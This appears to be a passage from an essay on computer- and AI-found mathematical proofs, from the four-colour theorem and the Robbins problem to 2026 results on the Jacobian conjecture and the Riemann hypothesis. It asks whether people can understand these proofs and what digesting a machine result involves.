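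The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Proofs had always been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could look over the whole argument and check it. Appel and Haken's readers had to rely on a computer run, which in Tymoczko's view made their knowledge partly experimental. He imagined Martians who trust a mathematical genius called Simon. Simon at first publishes proofs that others can follow, but later announces that some are too long to print and that he has checked them himself. Eventually the Martians accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer had much the same logic.

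Paul Teller replied that surveying is only a way of checking proofs, and that people can change how they check without changing what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long calculations on paper also depend on assuming that somebody calculated correctly, so the experimental element was not new. These replies seem right about whether the theorem is known. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and Georges Gonthier later had software check the entire argument from axioms.

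Neither reply claims that the computer's work explains why four colours are enough. William Thurston, a leading geometer, argued in 1994 that mathematicians' real aim is to advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought people were uneasy about Appel and Haken's proof because they wanted to understand it, and that doubts about the theorem had little to do with their unease. Readers can see what the proof's list of arrangements is for and why the argument would break down if one of them failed the test, but they can't see why all of them pass.

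### The Robbins problem

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". If x + y means "x or y" and n(x) means "not x", three equations are enough to derive all its laws, as Edward Huntington showed in 1933. Two of them say that order and grouping don't matter in a sum. Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

This equation is easy to verify in Boolean algebra, where it means that "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true exactly when x is. The difficult question is whether this equation and the two about sums together imply all the other laws. Robbins and Huntington couldn't answer it, and neither could Alfred Tarski and his students.

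Steve Winker made the problem more manageable in the early 1980s by showing that it would be enough to prove that there are always two elements C and D for which C + D = C, or even just n(C + D) = n(C). In ordinary Boolean algebra, D can be "false", because "C or false" is the same as C. The Robbins equation doesn't mention "false", so one has to prove that such a pair exists. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) stresses that the machine's later success depended on this lemma, which a human mathematician had supplied.

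William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave the remaining problem to EQP, a theorem-proving program he had written. EQP works by rewriting equations. It looks for a place where one equation matches part of another, makes the replacement and adds the result to its collection. One can do this kind of step by hand. In the Robbins equation, replace x with n(x + y), and y with x + n(y):

n(n(n(x + y) + x + n(y)) + n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y)))) = n(x + y).

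The second of the two terms inside the outermost n is the left side of the Robbins equation, so we can replace it with x:

n(n(n(x + y) + x + n(y)) + x) = n(x + y).

EQP could then combine this new equation with others. Each step is easy to check but hard to choose, because two expressions can match in a huge number of ways. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives the example of matching x + x + x with y + z + u + v, which can be done in 1,044,569 ways when order and grouping don't matter. EQP used a shortcut that kept only 139 of them, at the risk of missing a proof.

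In October 1996, after a search of about eight days, EQP found a 15-step proof that the pair Winker needed always exists. McCune then used it to guide Otter, another of his programs, to a more detailed version, which a separate proof checker confirmed.

A 15-step proof is surveyable, so Tymoczko's objection doesn't apply. But readers understand less of its plan than of the four-colour proof's. They know from Winker's lemma what the program was looking for, but not why these 15 equations lead to it. They are like someone who checks Kraitchik's factorisation of 2041 without knowing how he chose his four numbers.

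### What people did with the Robbins proof

Mathematicians soon tried to make the proof more readable. Bernd Dahn published a simplified version in 1998, which he called a revision of McCune's computer-generated solution. The philosopher Branden Fitelson also wrote an article on the proof, *Using Mathematica to Understand the Computer Proof of the Robbins Conjecture*.

Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, claimed that people could fill in the proof and understand it if they changed the notation. He draws a box around an expression to mean "not" and puts expressions side by side to mean "or". *Box Algebra, Boundary Mathematics*, his introduction to the notation, notes that one can write brackets instead of boxes. The Robbins equation is then

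((xy)(x(y))) = x,

and the equation derived above becomes

(((xy)x(y))x) = (xy).

This notation makes the equations much shorter, and a reader can ignore order and grouping because they no longer matter. She can also more easily see where one equation occurs inside another, which should help her rebuild the proof as well as follow it. But she would still have to remember which replacements to make, because the notation doesn't show why to choose them.

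Neither Dahn's revision nor Kauffman's seems to have produced an idea that solved a different problem. Kauffman's notation is useful elsewhere, but it derives from George Spencer-Brown's book *Laws of Form*, not from the machine, and Kauffman had written about the Robbins problem in 1990, six years before EQP solved it. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, every proof known by 2000 was based on EQP's. By contrast, physicists extracted a principle from Melvin's strange design and used it in new experiments.

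### A single axiom for logic

One can write all of Boolean algebra with a single operation, NAND, where p·q means "not both p and q". Henry Sheffer gave three axioms for such an operation in 1913. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, searched through possible axioms by computer and reports that on 29 January 2000 he found a single equation from which all the others follow:

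((p·q)·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)) = r.

Wolfram sent McCune's group 25 candidate equations to study in February 2000, according to *Simple Axiom Systems for Boolean Algebra* (Veroff, 2000). *Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra* (McCune, Veroff and colleagues, 2002) proved that two of them are each sufficient on their own and that no shorter equation is. One of the two is Wolfram's axiom written backwards. *A single axiom for Boolean algebra* (Burris, 2025), a post about Wolfram's claim, led to an online discussion of who was first. One participant, Bruno Le Floch, thought Wolfram might well have found both axioms before McCune's group, although the group published first.

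As with the Robbins equation, anyone can check that the axiom is true. There are only eight ways to make p, q and r true or false. The hard part is deriving the other laws, which Wolfram also left to a program. Its first step combines the axiom with itself. One such combination is fairly easy to follow if we write s for p·((p·r)·p) and put s in place of p in the axiom:

((s·q)·r)·(s·((s·r)·s)) = r.

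Written out in full, (s·r)·s is

((p·((p·r)·p))·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)),

which is the left side of the axiom with (p·r)·p in place of q. It therefore equals r, so

((s·q)·r)·(s·r) = r.

The first round of combinations of this kind produces 24 new equations, and the program's proof that a·b = b·a uses four of them. The next round produces 31,431 more, of which the proof uses 13.

McCune and colleagues' other axiom, (x·((y·x)·x))·(y·(z·x)) = y, has a shorter proof, which they printed in full. The first five equations in it contain 19, 15, 10, 14 and 6 letters. If we replace every letter in the third and fourth with x, and write s for x·((x·x)·x), they become

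s·(x·s) = x and x·(s·(x·s)) = s.

Substituting the first into the second gives x·x = s, which is the fifth equation. This step is easy to follow, but it is hard to imagine why anyone would have tried it. The proof reaches x·y = y·x at its 20th equation and finishes after 66 steps.

### Wolfram's attempt to understand his proof

Each step of the proof is easy to verify, but in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* (2018) Wolfram still asked why his axiom works. He tried hard to find out in January 2025 in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, which counts a proof as understood if a person can follow and reproduce it, ideally with a moment of sudden insight. The current version of the proof has 307 steps, and its longest lemma (intermediate result) has 60 symbols. He concentrated on the proof that a·b = b·a, which takes 104 steps and seems to contain much of the difficulty.

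Without its lemmas, this proof would need 83,314 applications of the axiom to get from a·b to b·a, and the expressions would grow to more than 60,000 symbols before shrinking again. In a proof written by a mathematician, a lemma that saves so much work usually expresses some idea. Wolfram looked for such ideas in the lemmas that led directly to many others, but the only familiar lemma among them was a·b = b·a itself.

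Wolfram then looked for lemmas that might serve as landmarks, as famous theorems do in human proofs. His program proved 1,341 short statements about NAND from the axiom. The proofs used lemmas about 200,000 times in total, but only about 1,200 of the lemmas were different, and 49 appeared in every proof. But these 49 tended to be long and to come at the beginning, where the program was still combining the axiom with itself. Assuming them from the start cut the proof of a·b = b·a to 51 lemmas but made it no easier to understand. In another case, adding two simple lemmas shortened a proof from 56 steps to nine, but Wolfram still found the nine steps "remarkably hard to follow".

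Wolfram also considered introducing notation for the most common expressions, but this would hardly have shortened the proof. He worked out which small operation tables satisfied each lemma, hoping to see the proof gradually narrow the possibilities to NAND and its close relative NOR. But the sets of tables had no obvious relation to one another.

The language models he consulted were no more successful. One that he asked for a proof assumed that grouping doesn't matter for the operation, which is false for NAND. When he supplied the finished proof and asked for an explanation, the models typically wrote a general essay, and when pressed for details they eventually repeated his own input. He also asked whether the lemmas were known in other areas of mathematics. Some answers discussed lemmas that weren't in the proof, and the occasional connections they suggested didn't quite fit. These were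 the models of early 2025, so their failure is weak evidence about what later ones could find.

Wolfram concludes that the theorem may have no explanation. He appeals to computational irreducibility, his name for the fact that the outcome of some processes can be learned only by running every step. He thinks the theorem probably "just happens to be true" in this sense, and that mathematics will become more like an experimental science if such results become common.

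### Whether there is an explanation to find

Wolfram's failure to find a simple explanation is some evidence that none exists, because he tried several sensible methods, but it isn't strong evidence. He says nobody has made much headway in 25 years, though it is unclear how many people have seriously tried. Irreducibility implies that some results have no short proof, but not that this is one of them. Wolfram hasn't shown that his proof is close to the shortest. When he tested the program on 5,062 lemmas reachable in two steps, it most often took four. He accepts that this one proof can't settle the question and that somebody might find a suitable abstraction, so he offers the problem as a challenge.

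Researchers have already made a longer machine proof readable. *Studying Algebraic Structures using Prover9 and Mace4* (2019) describes a theorem about hoops, a kind of algebra related to logic. A program took almost seven hours to find a 624-step proof of it. The researchers searched this proof for useful lemmas and ran the program again with them. They ended up with a small set of lemmas from which the program could prove the theorem in a fraction of a second, and then wrote out a proof for people. Some of the lemmas describe how the basic operations relate to new ones the researchers had defined. Wolfram searched for lemmas in a similar way but found none that meant anything to him. Length is therefore a poor reason to think that a proof has no explanation, though hoops may have been an easier case.

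People have also made part of the proof for McCune and colleagues' other axiom more intelligible. The Lean community's *Minimal Sheffer stroke axioms for Boolean algebra* contains a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. After proving that x·y = y·x, this version derives the rest using familiar notions such as "not", "or" and an ordering of the elements. The strange steps are now mostly the ten numbered equations before that point, which still follow Otter's proof closely.

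Some related questions already have good answers. Ranganathan Padmanabhan and Robert Quackenbush published a general method in 1973 for constructing a single axiom for theories like Boolean algebra, so we know why one exists. But their method tends to produce enormous axioms, sometimes with tens of millions of symbols. McCune and colleagues explain why many short equations cannot work. For example, if the left side begins with r and the right side is r, the equation is also true of an operation that always returns its first input, so it can't force the operation to be NAND. This is understanding-why, since a person who has seen the reason can apply it to new equations.

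Nobody seems able to do the same for the equations that do work. These three, two of them written backwards for easier comparison, all come from Wolfram's list and are all true of NAND:

| Equation | Sufficient for all of Boolean algebra? |
|---|---|
| ((p·q)·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)) = r | Yes |
| ((p·q)·r)·(((p·r)·p)·p) = r | Yes |
| ((p·q)·r)·(p·(p·(r·q))) = r | No |

The second equation differs from Wolfram's axiom only in the order of one product. According to Le Floch, Wolfram wrote in 2018 that only two equations of this size were sufficient. But McCune and colleagues had reported in 2003, on the web page that accompanies their paper, that Thomas Hillenbrand had used another program to prove two more sufficient, including this second equation. Later that year they added that somebody had found a counterexample to the third equation. In 2025 Le Floch ran some quick computer experiments on the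 list, which left 17 of the 25 equations undecided. The list would be a good transfer test for anyone who claims to understand Wolfram's axiom, because they should be able to say which of the others are sufficient, and why, without running a theorem prover.

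## Machine results in mathematics that people went on to explain

Wolfram could check every step of the proof of his axiom but could not find an idea in it. But mathematicians have explained why several other machine results hold, and in some cases used those explanations to prove more. How much they had to learn from the machine varied considerably.

### A clue about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends or stretches the loop. Some invariants are geometric. The space around many knots has a natural geometry, which gives it a definite volume and definite lengths. The signature, a whole number, is an invariant from a different part of knot theory, and nobody knew of a close connection between it and the geometric invariants.

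In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with the Oxford mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby to look for a link between a knot's signature and its geometric invariants. They trained a network to predict the signature from a list of these invariants. It did far better than chance, so the list had to contain information about the signature. They then measured how much a small change in each invariant changed the prediction. Three invariants mattered most, and a second network given only those three did about as well as the first.

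All three numbers describe the surface of a thin tube around the knot. One can cut this surface open and flatten it into a parallelogram. One side, the meridian μ, goes once around the string, and the other, the longitude λ, runs along its whole length. Juhász and Lackenby treated the sides as complex numbers and defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = real part of λ/μ.

Suppose someone leaves the meridian at a right angle and walks straight ahead until she reaches it again. She has then gone once along the longitude, minus some number of meridians, and that number is the slope. The mathematicians conjectured that twice the signature never differs from the slope by more than a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant. This fitted their data, but they then constructed knots for which it was false. These knots contain long twisted sections, which make some closed paths in the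 surrounding space very short. The theorem they finally proved allows for this:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ r³,

where c is a constant and r, the injectivity radius, is small when there are very short closed paths.

Three numbers were enough for the network to predict the signature well, but the mathematicians thought of dividing one side by the other, saw what the result meant, found the exceptions and proved the theorem. The case shows that a network can help experts decide where to look, much as the saliency maps did for the retina. It hardly tests whether people can understand a machine's idea, because the mathematicians came up with the idea themselves.

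### A counterexample anyone can check

The machine contributed much more to the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture. A polynomial map takes a point, say (x, y, z), and calculates the coordinates of a new point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches or shrinks small volumes near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed as a question in 1939, is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the whole map. According to SciTechDaily, the famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner claimed proofs that contained subtle errors.

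On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map F sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

For the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term with an x or a y in it vanishes, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the three coordinates are

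−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The map sends both points to the same place, so it cannot have an inverse. The determinant is −2 everywhere. Confirming this by hand takes a long calculation, but a computer can do it almost at once. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions, and also in every higher dimension, since one can leave the extra coordinates unchanged.

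This calculation settles the matter, but someone who has done it still doesn't know why everything cancels. The determinant of a map of this degree could have had 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them are zero. Even allowing for the lower degrees of the second and third coordinates, 679 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, and someone designing such a map can choose only 239 coefficients of the map itself.

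### Tao's digestion

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the Fields Medalist Terence Tao tried to find out why the counterexample works. He uses "digestion" to mean reworking a correct result until people see why it holds and how it fits what they know. He posted his account on his blog, *What's new*, two days after the announcement.

His starting point is the multiplication of simple polynomials. Take a linear one and a quadratic one,

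L = as + bt and Q = cs² + dst + et²,

and multiply them to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors. Any of the three can serve as L, with the other two multiplied together as Q, so there are three ways to get the same cubic, and nobody can tell from the product alone which pair produced it.

But if we already know L and Q approximately, we can tell. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so we can still see which root belongs to L, provided that L and Q have no root in common. Tao ensures this by requiring

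a²e − abd + b²c = 1,

because the left side is zero exactly when they share a root. The condition also stops anyone from doubling L and halving Q, which would leave the product unchanged. Multiplication is then reversible near every allowed pair but not as a whole, which is just what a counterexample needs.

The five coefficients satisfy one condition, which leaves four dimensions. Tao reduces these to three by considering only products in which the coefficient of s²t is 1. Three numbers x, y and z, which may take any values, then describe every allowed pair, with a = x and b = 1 + xy. The expression 1 + xy, which appears repeatedly in the formula for F, is one of the coefficients of L. The first coordinate of F is the coefficient of t³ in the product, and the second and third are twice the coefficients of st² and s³.

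The point (−1/4, 0, 0) therefore stands for the cubic s²t − t³/4, which equals t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). Its three factorisations give the two points we checked and one more.

| L | Q | Point (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| t | s² − t²/4 | (0, 0, −1/4) |
| s − t/2 | st + t²/2 | (1, −3/2, 13/2) |
| −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 | (−1, 3/2, 13/2) |

A reader who has followed this far can find other points that F sends to the same place by picking any cubic with three different factors, setting the coefficient of s²t to 1, and working out the three pairs. She can also say what happens when two factors coincide. For s²t, L has to be t, because s would share a root with Q, so only one point goes to (0, 0, 0). If the cubic is t(s − ut)(s + ut) with u very small, the other two points have x = 1/(2u) and x = −1/(2u). When u is 1/200, for example, they are at x = 100 and x = −100. The determinant prevents points from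 merging, but these two can still go off to infinity as u shrinks. This is understanding-why by Hills's standard, since the reader can draw new conclusions from the reasons.

One step still looked like a coincidence to Tao. Three kinds of restriction would reduce four dimensions to three, but only one kind leaves a space that x, y and z can describe so neatly. He could verify this by calculation but said he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), published the following month, gave a general criterion that picks out the same kind without using coordinates.

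Tao said he had discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Andy Jiang had already posted a geometric explanation of the example in a comment the day after the announcement, and he had also used AI to find it. So machines helped with the explanation as well as the discovery. But Tao decided what counted as an explanation and could point to where his own fell short.

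### Whether people can now build such examples

Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985, asked in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) how someone could have found Alpöge's map without AI. He began with the polynomial x + x²y, which is a simple product of two factors and has partial derivatives that are never both zero. He added a term in z to get x + x²y + x³z and made this the third coordinate of his map. He then looked for the other two coordinates, making the simplest choice at every step. After a few pages of school-level algebra and calculus, he arrived at a map with Jacobian determinant −1/9, which is Alpöge's map with the coordinates rescaled.

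This is an excellent example of rebuilding, but it doesn't show that van den Essen could have found the map himself. He had seen the answer, and a former student, Stefan Maubach, had pointed out that its third coordinate is a product of two factors. Knowing that a solution existed also gave him a reason to persist. He writes that he first assumed it was too much to hope that x + x²y could be part of a counterexample in three dimensions.

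The day after the announcement, a mathematician named Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples. For every whole number d from 3 upwards, the family includes a map that typically sends d points to one. David Speyer explained the mechanism three days later. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, illustrates it with a parabola. Two tangents to the parabola pass through any point outside it. A suitable cubic curve has three tangents through a typical point, so a map that takes each position on each tangent line to its place in the plane is three-to-one.

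The determinant of this map is 2γ, where γ measures the distance from the point where the tangent touches the curve. To remove γ, one adds a third variable, x, and multiplies or divides the coordinates by suitable quantities. Apart from a constant, these steps multiply the determinant by x³, γ, 2γ² and 1/(γx)³, and everything except the constant cancels. This explains why all the other coefficients vanish. The remaining difficulty is to choose a curve for which the divisions leave no remainder, so that the result is a polynomial.

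Anyone who understands this can start from another curve. Gao extended the method to higher dimensions, found new maps in four and five dimensions, and proved that some of them do not reduce to three-dimensional examples. He had the main idea, and Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing. People have therefore passed the hardest of the tests for understanding, extension to new problems, though with a machine's help.

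Their understanding is limited, because nobody has been able to use the new ideas to prove or disprove the conjecture in two dimensions. That case was still open in November 2026, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026). Van den Essen's starting polynomial, x + x²y, cannot work there because it has degree three, and an old theorem rules out any counterexample in which one coordinate has prime degree.

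### Points at distance one

Alpöge's map fits into a few lines, but the machine proof that mathematicians had to explain in May 2026 draws on deep number theory. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does quite well. Since 5 = 1² + 2², every point well inside the grid has eight others at a distance of √5. It has 16 at a distance of √65 and 32 at a distance of √1105, because 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, and each further prime that is a sum of two squares doubles the number. Shrinking the grid then makes the chosen distance equal to 1. But each new prime is larger than the last, so the grid has to grow very quickly, and the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that none would keep giving n¹⁺ᵉ pairs as n grows, for any fixed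 e above zero.

An internal model at OpenAI proved him wrong. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter version of the model's proof, which nine mathematicians digested and simplified, along with their reflections. The points of a square grid are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new construction replaces them with a sequence of ever larger number systems. In each system, a fixed prime such as 101 splits into more factors than before, so the number of unit distances grows without larger primes. These systems form regular lattices in spaces of increasing dimension. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the final set of points as the flattened shadow of such a lattice.

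The mathematicians understood the proof well enough to see which parts were unnecessary. The model had used many primes once each, and Will Sawin noticed after reading the proof that one prime used many times would do. Alon and colleagues also replaced the model's sequence of number systems with one that is easier to describe. Their version gives about n to the power 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ pairs. The excess over 1 is tiny, but it is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. Sawin later raised the exponent to 1.014114 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). The best known upper bound on the exponent is 4/3, so mathematicians still don't know the maximum number of pairs.

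The people who explained the construction also cannot easily picture it. Sawin told Gizmodo that neither OpenAI's paper nor the two he was involved in gives an example for a particular number of points. A person can evidently understand why a construction works for all sufficiently large sets without having seen an example.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks the proof shows that number theory has more to offer questions of this kind than people suspected, but that it brings no powerful new geometric tools. He thinks people missed the construction because one person would have had to doubt Erdős, believe that his grid could be generalised, spend a long time on it and know the right number theory.

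Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how far a proof lies from what experts already know. Imagine the shortest series of hints that would let them rebuild it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the experts then need time t, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t,

because without the hints they could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. Ten bits of hints would mean 1,024 possibilities, and twenty bits would mean about a million. For the unit-distance proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. A later one, which Sawin suggested, would be to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, and that the proof Larry Guth and Nets Katz found for a related problem of Erdős's would need a longer one.

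He admits he is speculating, but the idea makes the difference between finding and rebuilding more precise. It also suggests why the explanation came so quickly. The model's proof combined techniques that experts in number theory already had, and the text the model generated on the way to the proof includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look". Readers of the proof for Robbins's problem had no such remark. A proof that needed thousands of bits of hints could be just as correct but take far longer to explain.

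### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis in half a page

In October 2026 specialists faced a machine proof of a much more important statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2, and in November 2026 Alpöge announced a machine-checked proof of this. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker and states only that the real parts of these zeros all stay at least some fixed distance below 1. Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) compares the region where the zeros can lie to an eight-lane road. OpenAI's result clears the outermost lane on each side, so none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or below 1/8. Before that, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a strip along the edge that gets ever narrower farther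 down the road.

OpenAI released the proof on 6 October among 722 manuscripts by an internal model. Some of the manuscripts later had to be corrected or withdrawn, according to Siobhan Roberts in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. By 19 October, specialists who had examined the proof generally agreed that it was correct. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) says that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

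The proof ran to 49 pages. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called OpenAI's papers on the subject "horribly written" and thought any journal would reject them outright. Within a few weeks, however, he said he had summarised the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. This report is second-hand, and the summary presumably states only the central idea, for specialists who can supply the estimates themselves. Nobody has produced even that kind of summary for Wolfram's proof.

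Radziwiłł was also an unusually well-prepared reader. The work drew on techniques that he and Alexander Dunn had developed earlier, according to an account by Dunn's university cited in kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*. A mathematician who didn't know these techniques would probably find the half page no easier than the 49 pages. A second manuscript, dated 5 October and edited by people for readability, establishes the weaker bound of 11/12, and Dunn said he believed it to be correct.

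Later papers give some idea of who understands the result. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) uses the bound of 7/8 without explaining it. The de Bruijn–Newman constant is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. If the 7/8 bound is right, the constant is at most 0.13963, whereas the previous limit was 0.2. The paper's author assumed the 7/8 bound and had examined neither OpenAI's proof nor the formalised version. Using a theorem this way is legitimate, but it doesn't involve understanding why the theorem is true.

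*Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps OpenAI's formulas but feeds the bound of 7/8 back into the argument, which removes a loss in the original estimates and yields a better bound. This requires knowing where the argument loses something, though OpenAI's Codex helped with the search and might have found some of these places. The strongest evidence of understanding comes from *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), which replaces the numbers built from the square root of −3 in OpenAI's manuscript with numbers built from the square root of −1. It excludes zeros only above 599/600. The author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it. Someone who can choose a different setting and expect the argument to work there understands more than its individual steps, even if a machine fills in the details.

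### Five stages of a result

In a talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and incorporating it into theory and teaching. According to Superinteressante, he said AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but cannot do the other three alone.

The first two stages can come long before the rest. In August 2026 Alpöge announced another result found with Claude, a "complex structure" on the six-dimensional sphere, which mathematicians had sought since 1947. A complex structure is a consistent way to label the sphere's points with complex numbers, one region at a time. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI proved a version of the statement formally. But the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Kakaes, in *Transformation*, that the written proof was very hard to check, and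 that the effort to digest it and relate it to the formal version had "just begun". By then Phillip Engel had already written a note that streamlined and explained the argument.

It is less clear that the third stage belongs to people. Jiang found his geometric account of the Jacobian counterexample with AI. When Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales studies a machine proof, he first asks an AI system for the new ideas and the overall picture, rather than reading the proof directly. He then tries to fill in the details himself. This seems a sensible way to learn, because filling in the details would expose a wrong or empty explanation, such as the general essays language models wrote about Wolfram's proof. A reader who stopped after the overall picture could easily believe they understood the proof when they didn't.

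Digestion is different because it consists of people coming to understand something, which a machine can make easier but cannot do for them. Tao also thinks machine proofs make digestion harder in one respect. A person who spends months on a problem learns which approaches fail and which steps matter, and some of this ends up in the finished paper. He calls this surrounding knowledge a "penumbra" and warns that a machine proof can be entirely correct without it. Van den Essen supplied some of it for the Jacobian counterexample by writing down the choice he made at each step and why it seemed the simplest.

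None of these results has had time to reach the fifth stage, which can take generations. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Tao recalled that Kepler worked out three laws of planetary motion from observations but could not explain them. About a century later, Newton gave a theory that explained all three.

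## The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, verified before anyone understood them

In autumn 2026, two problems reached verification, the second of Tao's stages, before anyone had got far with the third. Both were among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. OpenAI announced a solution to one and Levent Alpöge announced a solution to the other. Both solutions came with a Lean proof that software could check, and in Alpöge's case that proof was the only thing to read.

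### A written proof and a different Lean proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. On 8 September OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript, with a Lean proof, claiming blowup can happen. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof, and that almost a month later mathematicians were still trying to work out whether it was correct and whether it added to their understanding.

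In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, their general point is that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may provide no evidence for the written argument. This can happen because a model that cannot translate a step may find another way to reach the same theorem.

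Suppose someone writes that 16/64 = 1/4 because the sixes cancel. A program that checks the equation by multiplying will accept it, since the equation is true. But anyone who learned that method would simplify 36/64 to 3/4 instead of 9/16. Similarly, mathematicians may be studying a manuscript whose argument doesn't work, even though the Lean proof beside it is correct.

A mismatch can also be harmless. *On the number of elite primes* (2026) states that its accompanying Lean code proves a lemma by a different route from the written proof, so readers know they have to check the written argument themselves.

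The day after OpenAI's announcement, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians were now also using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable form. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working with Alpöge on related problems, held back a result because its Lean check had not finished.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI. That day Tao ranked three results by how "digested" they were, two from this work and one from Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis. In Torres's summary, the first was a readable proof of blowup for a related set of fluid equations, the second was the new Navier–Stokes proof, which was readable but incomplete, and the third, the Riemann result, existed only in Lean.

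### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a standard estimate. The generalized hypothesis does the same for primes grouped by their remainder when divided by a fixed number. Below a million, for example, 39,175 primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and 39,322 leave remainder 3. The estimate for each group is about 39,313. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that if the generalized hypothesis is true, every such count differs from its estimate by only about the square root of x, which is 1,000 here.

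In a four-page statement on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had proved both hypotheses with Claude. The work had taken about six weeks. He described the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who found a new proof of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Proving that analogue reduces to counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, with each zero repeated many times. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so if the degree is 100 and each solution counts as ten zeros, there are at most ten solutions.

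The repeats, which mathematicians call multiplicity, make the argument powerful. Differentiating a polynomial reveals them, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof instead uses theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift has the effect of one more repeat. Claude suggested how many lifts to chain together, and this was the step that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. A sum over the primes up to X needs a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand.

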